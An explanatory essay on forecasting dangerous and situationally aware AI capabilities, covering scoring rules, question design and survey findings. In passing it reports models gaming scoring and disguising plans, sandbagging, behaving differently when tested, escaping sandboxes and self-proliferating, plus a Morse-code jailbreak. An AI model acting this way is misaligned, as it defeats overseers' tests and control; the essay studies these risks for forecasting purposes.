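# Forecasting dangerous and situationally aware AI capabilities: which questions to ask and which methods to use

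## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

AI capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, how they will behave, and how they will affect people. It currently focuses mainly on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. These models can also work as agents, operating a computer and taking many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A forecast is usually a probability assigned to a statement that will turn out true or false, such as a 30% chance that some model passes a certain test before a certain date.

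Governments and AI companies want these estimates because evidence of harm tends to arrive late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this an "evidence dilemma": a government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, or leave society exposed if it waits for conclusive data. Forecasts offer a better basis than a hunch for acting in the meantime. But people forecasting AI may be predicting quite different things, and success at predicting one carries over poorly to the others.

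### Capability, propensity, harm and effect

A capability is something a model can do. Bengio and colleagues add "in specific conditions" to their definition, which matters because the same model can do more with better tools. A propensity is how readily a model does something it can do. Harm is damage that actually occurs. A wider effect is a change in the economy or society, such as in jobs or revenue, and may be good, bad or neither.

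One example is writing software exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it, perhaps to run commands on someone else's machine.

| What the forecast concerns | A question about exploits | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model write a working exploit for a flaw that is new to it? | Test runs on an isolated computer |
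| Propensity | How often does it write one for a user who has no right to attack the target? | A count over many runs |
| Harm | Will attackers who use such exploits cause losses above a stated sum? | Incident reports and investigations |
| Wider effect | Will companies employ more security staff, or fewer? | Employment statistics |

The answers can differ in almost any combination. One model may write excellent exploits but refuse nearly every improper request, while a weaker model agrees every time but writes code that does not run. A model that is both able and willing does no damage if its only users are defenders who find and fix flaws, though its developer may still earn a lot of money from them. Losses can rise even when the best models have not improved, because more criminals have gained access to an older model or because a hospital has delayed its software updates.

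Recent cyberattacks show that AI capabilities and harms may not arrive in the order a forecaster expects. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks in 2025. The company's Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more skilled at cyberattack, came later. A forecaster who had treated that level of skill as a precondition for harm would not have expected the 2025 attacks.

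*PropensityBench* (2025) gives forecasters little reason to think they can infer a model's propensities from its general ability. It compared models' safety scores with their standing on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and found a correlation of about 0.10. General ability, measured this way, therefore accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in safety scores. This rules out the assumption that better models are, as such, safer or more dangerous, but it does not prove that dangerous capabilities and propensities are unrelated, because popularity in conversation is a crude proxy for skill at exploits. Propensities can also affect performance on tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when they differ in propensities such as risk aversion. A test score therefore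 reflects some mixture of what a model can do and what it is inclined to do.

### Situational awareness and evaluation awareness

One capability needs a definition of its own, because it affects the tests for all the others. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, from training through testing to deployment, the release for real use.
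2. It can recognise which of these stages it is in at the moment, wherever the stages differ enough to make that possible.
3. Its knowledge is self-locating: it knows that all this applies to itself.

Berglund and colleagues illustrate self-locating knowledge by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for it until he realizes the story might be about him. Similarly, a model could learn from research papers how developers test language models for safety, and which answers score well, but not use this knowledge because it does not recognize that it is one of those models. Once it does, it could pass a safety test the first time it sees one and behave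 differently after release. The same researchers ran experiments on one building block of this ability, hoping to predict when the full ability would appear.

Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also treats it as part of situational awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly as a capability, excluding the propensity to wonder about being tested and to act on the conclusion. A model might distinguish tests from real conversations very well when a researcher asks it to, but never bring up the possibility of a test on its own. A forecast that evaluation awareness will rise is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whether it refers to the capability or the propensity.

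Neither term implies consciousness. When Berglund and colleagues describe situational awareness as a form of self-awareness, they mean that a model connects its factual knowledge with its own predictions and actions. They also restate the definition as behaviours that an experimenter could test. Forecasters can make and score a forecast without knowing whether a model has any experiences.

### How a capability question gets an answer

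Forecasters often tie a capability question to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports that human experts score 22.0% on this test and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b scores 40.7%. The model's score is good evidence about its knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use the model to do the work. To test that, researchers run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

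Scores also depend on capability elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing time or further training. Li and colleagues had models sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, by answering questions about each one. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on one model and used them for every other model. Li and colleagues searched a pool of 20 questions for the best set for each model, and concluded that the fixed set had understated models' ability to tell tests from real use by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting. The choice of questions alone could therefore shift a result by more than half the gap between the weakest of their 12 models, at 0.76, and the strongest, at 0.89.

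A test can therefore show that a model is able to do something, but can seldom show that it is unable to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about bad behaviour: the worst that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model may do. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose excessive flattery the company's tests missed in April 2025. A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A "yes" result settles a forecasting question about a dangerous capability, but a "no" may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

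Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding how a question came out, which has to happen before a forecast can be scored. "Will AI be able to hack by 2028?" has no such criteria, so two honest people could look at the same events and disagree about the answer. A usable version states which models count, what software they must break into, how many attempts and which tools they get, who judges success, and what the deadline is.

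### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the formula as

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions: perfect foresight earns 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets exactly 0.25. Superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, average 0.086 on the question set ForecastBench after an adjustment for difficulty. Some authors double the formula, so that the scale runs from 0 to 2, and their figures need halving before any comparison.

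Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens. The penalty is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025, much higher than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If the event does not happen, the penalty is 0.0025 for the 5% forecast and still 0.25 for the 50% forecast. Over twenty such events, of which one happens, a forecaster who says 5% each time gets a total penalty of 0.95, compared with 5 for one who says 50% each time.

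More generally, if an event has a true probability p, the expected cost of forecasting f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast has no effect on p(1 − p), which comes from the randomness of the event itself. The other term is smallest when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Unsquared distance from the outcome lacks this property, because a forecaster who believed 30% would do best by reporting 0%.

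Luck averages out only over many questions. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of rain forecasting, notes that an event happening after a low forecast does not by itself make the forecasting system poor. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probabilities, with others whose forecasts contained random errors. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test identified the better forecaster less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. These were easy conditions, with independent questions and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

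### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are much harder to score. Whether a disaster has a 0.1% or a 1% chance makes a tenfold difference to the expected loss, and so to how much it is worth paying for prevention, but mistaking one for the other barely changes the Brier score. The term (f − p)² depends only on the gap between forecast and truth, so a forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% loses 0.000081 on average, the same as one who says 50.9% when the truth is 50%. A superforecaster's average of 0.086 would hardly move if every tiny probability in it were wrong by a factor of ten.

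Suppose two forecasters answer a long series of independent questions about possible disasters, one always saying 0.1% and the other always 1%. Whenever no disaster happens, the 0.1% forecaster gains 0.000099 on the other. When one does happen, the 1% forecaster gains 0.0179, which outweighs about 180 questions without a disaster. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 questions pass without a disaster, which gives the 0.1% forecaster the better score despite being wrong by a factor of ten. The 0.1% forecaster is still ahead about 20% of the time after 300 questions and about 7% of the time after 1,000.

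A different formula helps somewhat. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a disaster strikes, the 0.1% forecast scores −6.9 and the 1% forecast −4.6, a clear difference. A forecast of 0% scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset. The larger problem is a shortage of evidence, which no formula can fix. If 100 questions in a row resolve "no", that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under a true rate of 0.1% as under 1%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes around 330 questions without a disaster.

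Some scholars argue that scoring should penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because underestimating a catastrophe is far worse. Karger and colleagues rightly reject this. Forecasters scored this way would report more risk than they believe there is, and a government that then added its own margin of safety would count the same caution twice. The government should instead account for the greater harm of underestimation when it decides how to act on the forecast.

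Scoring forecasts of AI catastrophes would take hundreds of resolved questions, which do not exist. Even in weather forecasting, where new outcomes arrive every day, *Radar Maxima* had a full year of data and could still check its forecasts of the heaviest rain only to a limited extent. Questions about AI disasters may take decades to resolve, and many depend on the same few developments, so ten of them may carry little more information than one. The estimates are also unstable because, as Karger and colleagues point out, people tend to overweight a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and to ignore it otherwise. As a partial remedy, they propose scoring forecasters on early warning signs that resolve soon and objectively. In the exploit example, these would be test results and counts of refusals, which can be collected by the hundred. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe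 from these signs remains a matter of argument that the scores do not test.

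## What safety researchers, companies and the public ask about future AI

Several published lists can help forecasters choose which early warning signs to watch. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. Its list of dangerous capabilities to test for covers psychological manipulation, AI research, autonomy, and knowledge useful in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. It also lists the abilities a model would need to undermine human control: planning and acting alone, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, mounting cyberattacks and doing AI research. The two lists overlap because a skill that helps a criminal can also help a model pursue a goal its developers never gave it.

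AI companies keep their own lists. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that companies tend to concentrate on categories they chose in advance, such as cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. This matters for forecasting because people can't write questions about dangers they haven't thought of. Song and colleagues give the example of a model that reliably explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release.

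### The safety questions

Most entries on these lists name an ability without giving resolution criteria. TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks* also gives a definition and a benchmark for each of nine dangerous capabilities. Most of the definitions come from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues and are easy to turn into forecasting questions.

Questions about attacks are the most familiar group. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the large surveys on AI's future, has published a full forecasting question about biology. In its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if models reached certain capabilities, or if certain safeguards were in place. These conditional forecasts give a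 government more information than a single number would. For chemistry, the question based on TakeoverBench's definition is whether a model can provide instructions that someone could actually follow to make and use a weapon. For cyberattack, the questions are whether a model can find flaws, write exploits, make good decisions once inside a system, and avoid detection throughout, and a model that does well on the first two could still fail as an attacker.

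Questions about automated AI research concern how far models can speed up the development of better models. They include whether a model can build a new AI system from scratch or adapt an existing one to a dangerous task, and how much more productive it makes the people who build such systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* used a narrower question that is easier to score, about the best accuracy any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Institute treats skill at hard coding tasks as a useful sign that models may soon help to improve AI itself. The link is loose, however, because solving problems that have a correct answer doesn't test whether a model can decide which experiment is worth running, as a researcher must.

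The next questions are about autonomous action and replication. They include whether a model can break out of the computer environment its developers put it in, exploit gaps in the monitoring, earn money, rent cloud computers and keep itself running on them. TakeoverBench calls this set of skills self-proliferation. A copy that pays for its own rented machines is much harder to stop than a model on its developer's servers, which the developer can switch off.

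The definitions raise two questions about persuasion: whether a model can talk people into things they would otherwise refuse to do, including unethical ones, and whether it can plan well enough among many competing actors to gain political influence. The benchmarks test for much less than the definitions require. MakeMeSay is a game in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a secret word. ForecastBench measures how well a model predicts future events, which takes different skills from gaining political influence.

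Questions about deception, cheating and sabotage mostly concern propensity. Song and colleagues ask how often, and why, models use their control-undermining capabilities against their developers' wishes. They describe a model that exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work and announced the plan with the words "let's hack". When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. One question about sabotage is whether a coding assistant would plant subtle bugs for someone to exploit later. For sandbagging, a forecaster could ask whether an AI company or an outside tester will confirm by the end of 2027 that a model underperformed on purpose without being told to. A "no" would be hard to interpret, because it could also mean that models sandbag too well for anyone to notice.

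TakeoverBench lists situational awareness as a dangerous capability in its own right. Can a model tell training, testing and real use apart, and behave differently in each? How much does it know about its surroundings, such as which company trains it, where the servers are and who has administrator access?

Coverage of these groups is uneven. TakeoverBench shows how long each benchmark has gone without an update. At one point in 2026, this was 13 months for chemical weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation, and 4 months for AI development, long-horizon planning and situational awareness. The best scores in the first three groups belonged to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both early-2025 models. Later models could probably beat those scores but had no published results, in which case a forecaster who extrapolated from the old scores would start a year out of date.

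### Why scientific reasoning is on the list

Companies sell the scientific skill of AI models, and most of its uses are good. It is also a safety question because it contributes to capabilities in two of the other groups, weapons and AI research. TakeoverBench's definitions of chemical and biological weapons capability both include making discoveries that lead to new weapons, which a model cannot do by repeating its training data. AI research is itself a science, so a model that gets better at forming and testing hypotheses may also get better at improving AI.

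Safety researchers can borrow many of their questions from existing surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper about a large recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a question on the highest score that any model would reach on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems. A quarter of the problems are at the level of advanced undergraduates or olympiad contestants, half need serious graduate-level background, and a quarter need an expert in the relevant specialty. In March 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini solved between 6% and 16% of the problems, depending on the tier. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers the survey's second wave, on science and medicine, includes a question on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

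How much such results should change a forecast depends on the danger. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and a mathematics score is weak evidence about any of these. AI research happens mostly on computers and uses a lot of mathematics and programming, so the same score is better evidence there. Science scores also have the practical advantage that companies are keen to publish them, whereas Song and colleagues note that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share.

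### What companies and the public want to know

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI in themed waves. Its published material describes at least 24 distinct questions from six waves (the first, second, fourth, fifth, eighth and ninth). Sorted by their most obvious purpose, the questions divide as follows.

| Set | Count | Questions |
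|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | A catastrophe from any cause; a catastrophe caused by AI; a smaller AI-driven disaster; losses from cybercrime; large economies turning authoritarian |
| Commercial | 4 | Driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips; AI companies' value per employee; tiny companies worth $10 billion; data-centre capacity |
| Public | 13 | Jobs by occupation; entry-level hiring; FrontierMath; Millennium Prize Problems; the speed of AI progress by 2030; the date of "rapid" progress; the date of human-level AI; what may enable or block it; AI's rank among historic technologies; its overall effect on the US; its effect on thinking and relationships; AI beating superforecasters; governments restricting a release |
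| Safety and commercial | 2 | Software agents' time horizon; hard programming problems |

Other people would sort a few of these questions differently, and a complete list of the panel's questions would change the proportions. But the five safety questions here all concern harm, and all come from a single wave on major risks, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. None covers what a model can do, how often it deceives people, or whether it can tell that it is being tested. Safety researchers therefore cannot directly reuse the panel's results for most of the questions in their own inventory.

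Commercial questions tend to be about figures that somebody already reports. The panel forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030, given an estimated share of 0.27% in late 2024. It also forecast top AI companies' value per employee, which the Forecasting Research Institute put at $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Another question asked for the year in which three companies with at most five full-time staff would each be worth $10 billion. An investor would also ask about revenue, and a product manager would ask about the price of using a model and its scores on tests that resemble customers' work.

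Public questions are more varied, and the most prominent are about human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that, in each mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Jobs are another common subject. The panel forecast employment in groups of occupations, using six occupations, including lawyers, architects and software developers, to represent white-collar work.

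Public forecasting sites and prediction trackers show the same tendency. One question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was whether the US would adopt new or wider export controls on advanced AI chips or on cloud access to AI computing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Those five concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the end of radiology as a job for humans, AI that is smarter than any person, AI writing 90% of code, and AI agents joining the workforce. The first three are public questions, and the last two are commercial because they are about adoption. Adding the RAND question and these five to the panel's 24 gives 5 safety questions, 6 commercial, 17 public and 2 that belong to two sets.

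### Six differences between the sets

| | Safety | Commercial | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the answer | Developers, regulators, security agencies | Investors, managers, customers | Voters, workers, legislators |
| Which case matters | The worst plausible one | The typical one | The general trend |
| Which model counts | The best version anyone could get, released or not | The product as sold | Usually the best publicly known model |
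| Warning needed | As long as a safeguard takes to build | A budget or product cycle | Months to decades |
| Can people observe the outcome? | Often only in part | Usually, in company accounts | Yes for statistics; by vote for human-level AI |
| Can the thing measured react? | Yes, both models and attackers | Companies can tune products to a test | People may respond to the forecast |

Safety forecasts have to persuade people who may not bear most of the damage, whereas a company that misjudges demand loses its own money. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged who was most responsible for dealing with 24 risks and who was most vulnerable to them. They assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered users and the general public most vulnerable. The law narrows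 this gap a little. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine large AI developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety frameworks, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. None of the twelve companies scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so a company may receive a good risk estimate without ever having said how much risk is too much.

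A company can often plan around the middle of a forecast, but a safety researcher needs to know about the worst outcomes, and people disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. MIT counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, around 800 million people, within five years. It asked separately about AI-driven events with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An accident causing $150 billion in damage would therefore be a catastrophe in the MIT study but fall in the lower category of the other. Comparing "the risk of AI catastrophe" across surveys requires checking these thresholds first.

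**Which model.** The panel's definition of human-level AI shows what a safety researcher would have to change. An unreleased model is not commercially available, but it can still be stolen, or cause trouble inside the company that built it. The price limit would have to go too, because a hostile state might happily pay fifty times the cost of human labour for a working weapon. So would the demand for reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

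1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is about 95%. Nobody would buy a product that fails 19 times out of 20, but it would be useful to an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success. The argument is strongest for software exploits, which a computer can test in seconds. It is much weaker for biology, where one failed attempt may take weeks of work and use up scarce materials.

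**How much warning.** Businesses can often adapt after a surprise. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries learned safety from their accidents, and that this may not work for AI because some harms could be global or irreversible. A safety forecast therefore has to arrive before the capability does, by at least the time needed to prepare. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every d months, becomes dangerous at level T, and the safeguard takes L months to build. Work on the safeguard then has to start when the measure reaches

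T × 2^(−L/d)

If models became dangerous once they could complete 40-hour tasks, the length of task they could complete doubled every four months, and a safeguard took a year to prepare, work on the safeguard would have to start when models could complete only 5-hour tasks and looked harmless to most people. These figures are invented, but the need for lead time is real. A forecast that is six months late can be a minor annoyance to an investor but leave a regulator too little time to act.

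Public questions get harder to settle as they become broader. Driverless trips appear in companies' financial reports, and the panel's organisers will ask at least three outside experts if the reports are missing. The panel's question on human-level AI resolves "yes" when more than half of its members agree that such AI exists, so the result depends on opinion as well as technology. With safety questions, the event may be obvious but its cause unclear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, when forecasters were asked how a major AI-driven harm event would happen, they most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They named deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. A question about such an event could therefore resolve "yes" because a mediocre model controlled a power grid badly, without providing any evidence about dangerous capabilities.

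People game the measurements used for all three sets of questions. A company can train its model for a popular benchmark, which is why Song and colleagues want testers to keep evaluation materials secure. Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when students avoid an occupation because experts expect it to shrink. Unlike a company's revenue, a situationally aware model may detect a test and behave differently. If so, more capable models may produce more reassuring results, and a forecaster who extends the trend will underestimate the danger.

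### Questions that belong to two sets

Some topics belong to more than one set, such as a software agent's time horizon. This is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known figures. TakeoverBench lists them under long-horizon planning, a dangerous capability, but a manager who wants to hand work to an agent needs them just as much.

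The two uses can call for different success rates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about tasks that models complete 80% of the time. That suits the manager, who has to pay someone to find and repair the failures. An attacker who can easily retry can work with 50% or far less, and so can a company that runs many research agents at once and uses a program to pick out the results that work. Models generally do worse on longer tasks, so a model's horizon is longer at 50% than at 80%. A safety researcher who relies on the manager's figure will therefore overestimate how much time is left. The time needed to put a safeguard in place also matters. The longest horizon at 80% was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A company could welcome this and update its plans, but a government that needed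 a year's notice had one fewer doubling left in which to prepare.

Cyber skill is harder to divide, since defenders and attackers use much the same abilities to find flaws. A security company wants to know how many real flaws a product finds per dollar and how many false alarms it raises. A safety researcher wants to know whether the model, with its safeguards removed, can complete an attack undetected. Neither learns much from the panel's cybercrime question, which uses losses reported to the FBI. These losses came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many of the panel's forecasters expected deception, through deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive future losses. The total could therefore double without any improvement in exploits, and it may be a better guide to persuasion skill than to hacking skill.

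Safety researchers, companies and the public all ask about ForecastBench, which tests how well AI predicts events. TakeoverBench uses it as a measure of political strategy, a dangerous capability. The panel's fifth wave turned it into a public contest by asking when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) treats it, at least implicitly, as a commercial matter, because the company sells superforecasters' predictions and argues that the best answer is superforecasters working with AI. All three groups can use the same score, but it suits safety researchers least, because predicting events is only a small part of gaining power over those events.

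Government restrictions on AI releases are counted above as a public question, but companies also lose sales over them, and safety researchers want to know if they prevent harm. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this did not meet the panel's criteria, because they require a restriction on the initial release and both models were already out. Anthropic's sales staff would surely have counted it as a restriction anyway. A safety researcher would first ask whether anyone dangerous had obtained access before June 12.

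## Choosing a question and wording it so that it can be scored

The groups of safety questions described above could yield hundreds of questions, far more than good forecasters have time to answer. One way to choose among them is by value of information, which is how much learning the answer to a question should change an important belief or decision, on average.

### How much an answer is worth

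Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some catastrophe at 5% and has time to follow only one of two questions.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk after a "yes" | Risk after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| Question B | 50% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

For both questions the average change in the risk is zero, because a forecaster who expected to end up higher should have moved already. Squaring each change before averaging stops the rises and falls from cancelling out:

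A: 0.2 × (0.13 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.05)² = 0.0016

B: 0.5 × (0.055 − 0.05)² + 0.5 × (0.045 − 0.05)² = 0.000025

Question A is therefore 64 times as informative as question B. Each result is also the average amount by which learning that question's answer would lower the forecaster's Brier penalty on the catastrophe question. For a correct forecast of 5%, that penalty averages 0.0475, so even learning the answer to question A would remove only about 3% of it.

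If q is the chance of a "yes", and r₁ and r₀ are the risks after a "yes" and a "no", the expected squared change simplifies to

q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)²

The first part, q(1 − q), is largest when both outcomes are equally likely and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes more predictable. The second part, the gap between the two possible conclusions, usually matters more because it is squared. Question B's outcome is more uncertain, but its gap is one percentage point, compared with ten for question A.

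A forecaster's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Someone who puts the risk at 5% cannot consistently believe that an event is 50% likely and would raise the risk to 13%, because half of 13% is already 6.5%. People make this mistake often enough that anyone collecting such forecasts should check for it.

A change in belief is useful only if somebody would act on it. If a government would fund an expensive safeguard once the risk passed 10%, only the answer to question A could trigger the spending. If the government's threshold were 15%, neither answer could change what it does, and it would do better to look for a third question. Forecasters can rarely do this calculation because few governments or companies state such a threshold, so they mostly measure changes in belief instead.

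### Interviewing experts to find better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts produce more informative questions than those already popular online. The questions concerned the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each, and promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. Interviewees named events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate of the risk a lot, usually for three dates before 2100. A chain of such events forms a conditional tree. Each branch shows the probability of an event given the events before it, and the tip of the branch shows the risk of extinction if all the events on that path have happened.

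The team turned these suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

The researchers measured informativeness with logarithms instead of squares. If c is the event in the question and U the catastrophe, the value of information is

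P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far a belief has moved from b to a. They then divided the result by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On this scale question A from the example scores 6.8% and question B 0.13%, so A is about 51 times as informative instead of 64.

Those two scores are close to the extremes in the study. The top question, about AI systems accidentally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3%. A popular question about AI matching human intelligence by 2040 scored 0.14%, and two others, about AI films and about language models playing chess, scored 0.00%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so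 chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40 times). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but chance is a more plausible explanation for that gap (p = .10).

Eight people are too few to show which single question is best. The top 2030 question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. It scored 3.55%, but one respondent's answers scored 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That person thought the event only 0.5% likely, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This scenario therefore accounted for half of the extinction risk they estimated. The score also depends on the formula, and on the squared measure this person's answers would score about 5% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues tested the differences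 between individual questions and found none statistically significant.

The comparison between the two sets is more robust. Without the top question, the remaining 2030 questions from the interviews still average about seven times as high as the popular ones. But the comparison favoured the interview questions, because the superforecasters' own snap judgements had helped to pick the shortlist, while the popular questions were included only because many people had answered them. People who post questions on forecasting sites also don't usually aim to learn about extinction. The result supports putting effort into finding and filtering questions, but it provides little evidence about how much of the gain came from the interviews and how much from the filtering.

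How informative a question seems also depends on who rates it. All eight superforecasters doubted that AI would cause extinction, and put the risk at 0.25% on average. Eleven more worried experts, who put it at about 17%, rated a few questions each. They considered the popular question about AI matching human intelligence the third most informative of the 13 they were given. The one they rated most informative was whether the world would still lack a capable and reliably well-behaved AI system in 2070, which scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. Overall, the experts expected to learn far more from questions resolving in 2050 to 2070 than from those resolving by 2030 (5.9% against 0.63%, p = .043). This is a problem for anyone who wants early warning, because an answer in 2070 will come too late for most of the decisions it could have improved.

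Ratings of single questions can't simply be added together, since two questions may reflect the same trend. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 possible combinations of answers to four top questions. If all four bad events happened, their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times. But by the time of this follow-up, two of the seven participants had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the main survey, which raised the average from about 0.25% to 0.94%. Drift of this size can be larger than the change in forecasts that the answer to most single questions would cause, so ratings of informativeness need regular updating.

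### A question that could move both sides

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would narrow a disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated, and searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

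The two groups' estimates barely changed. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed even these changes to something other than the arguments they had heard. Learning the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would close about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average, or roughly 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

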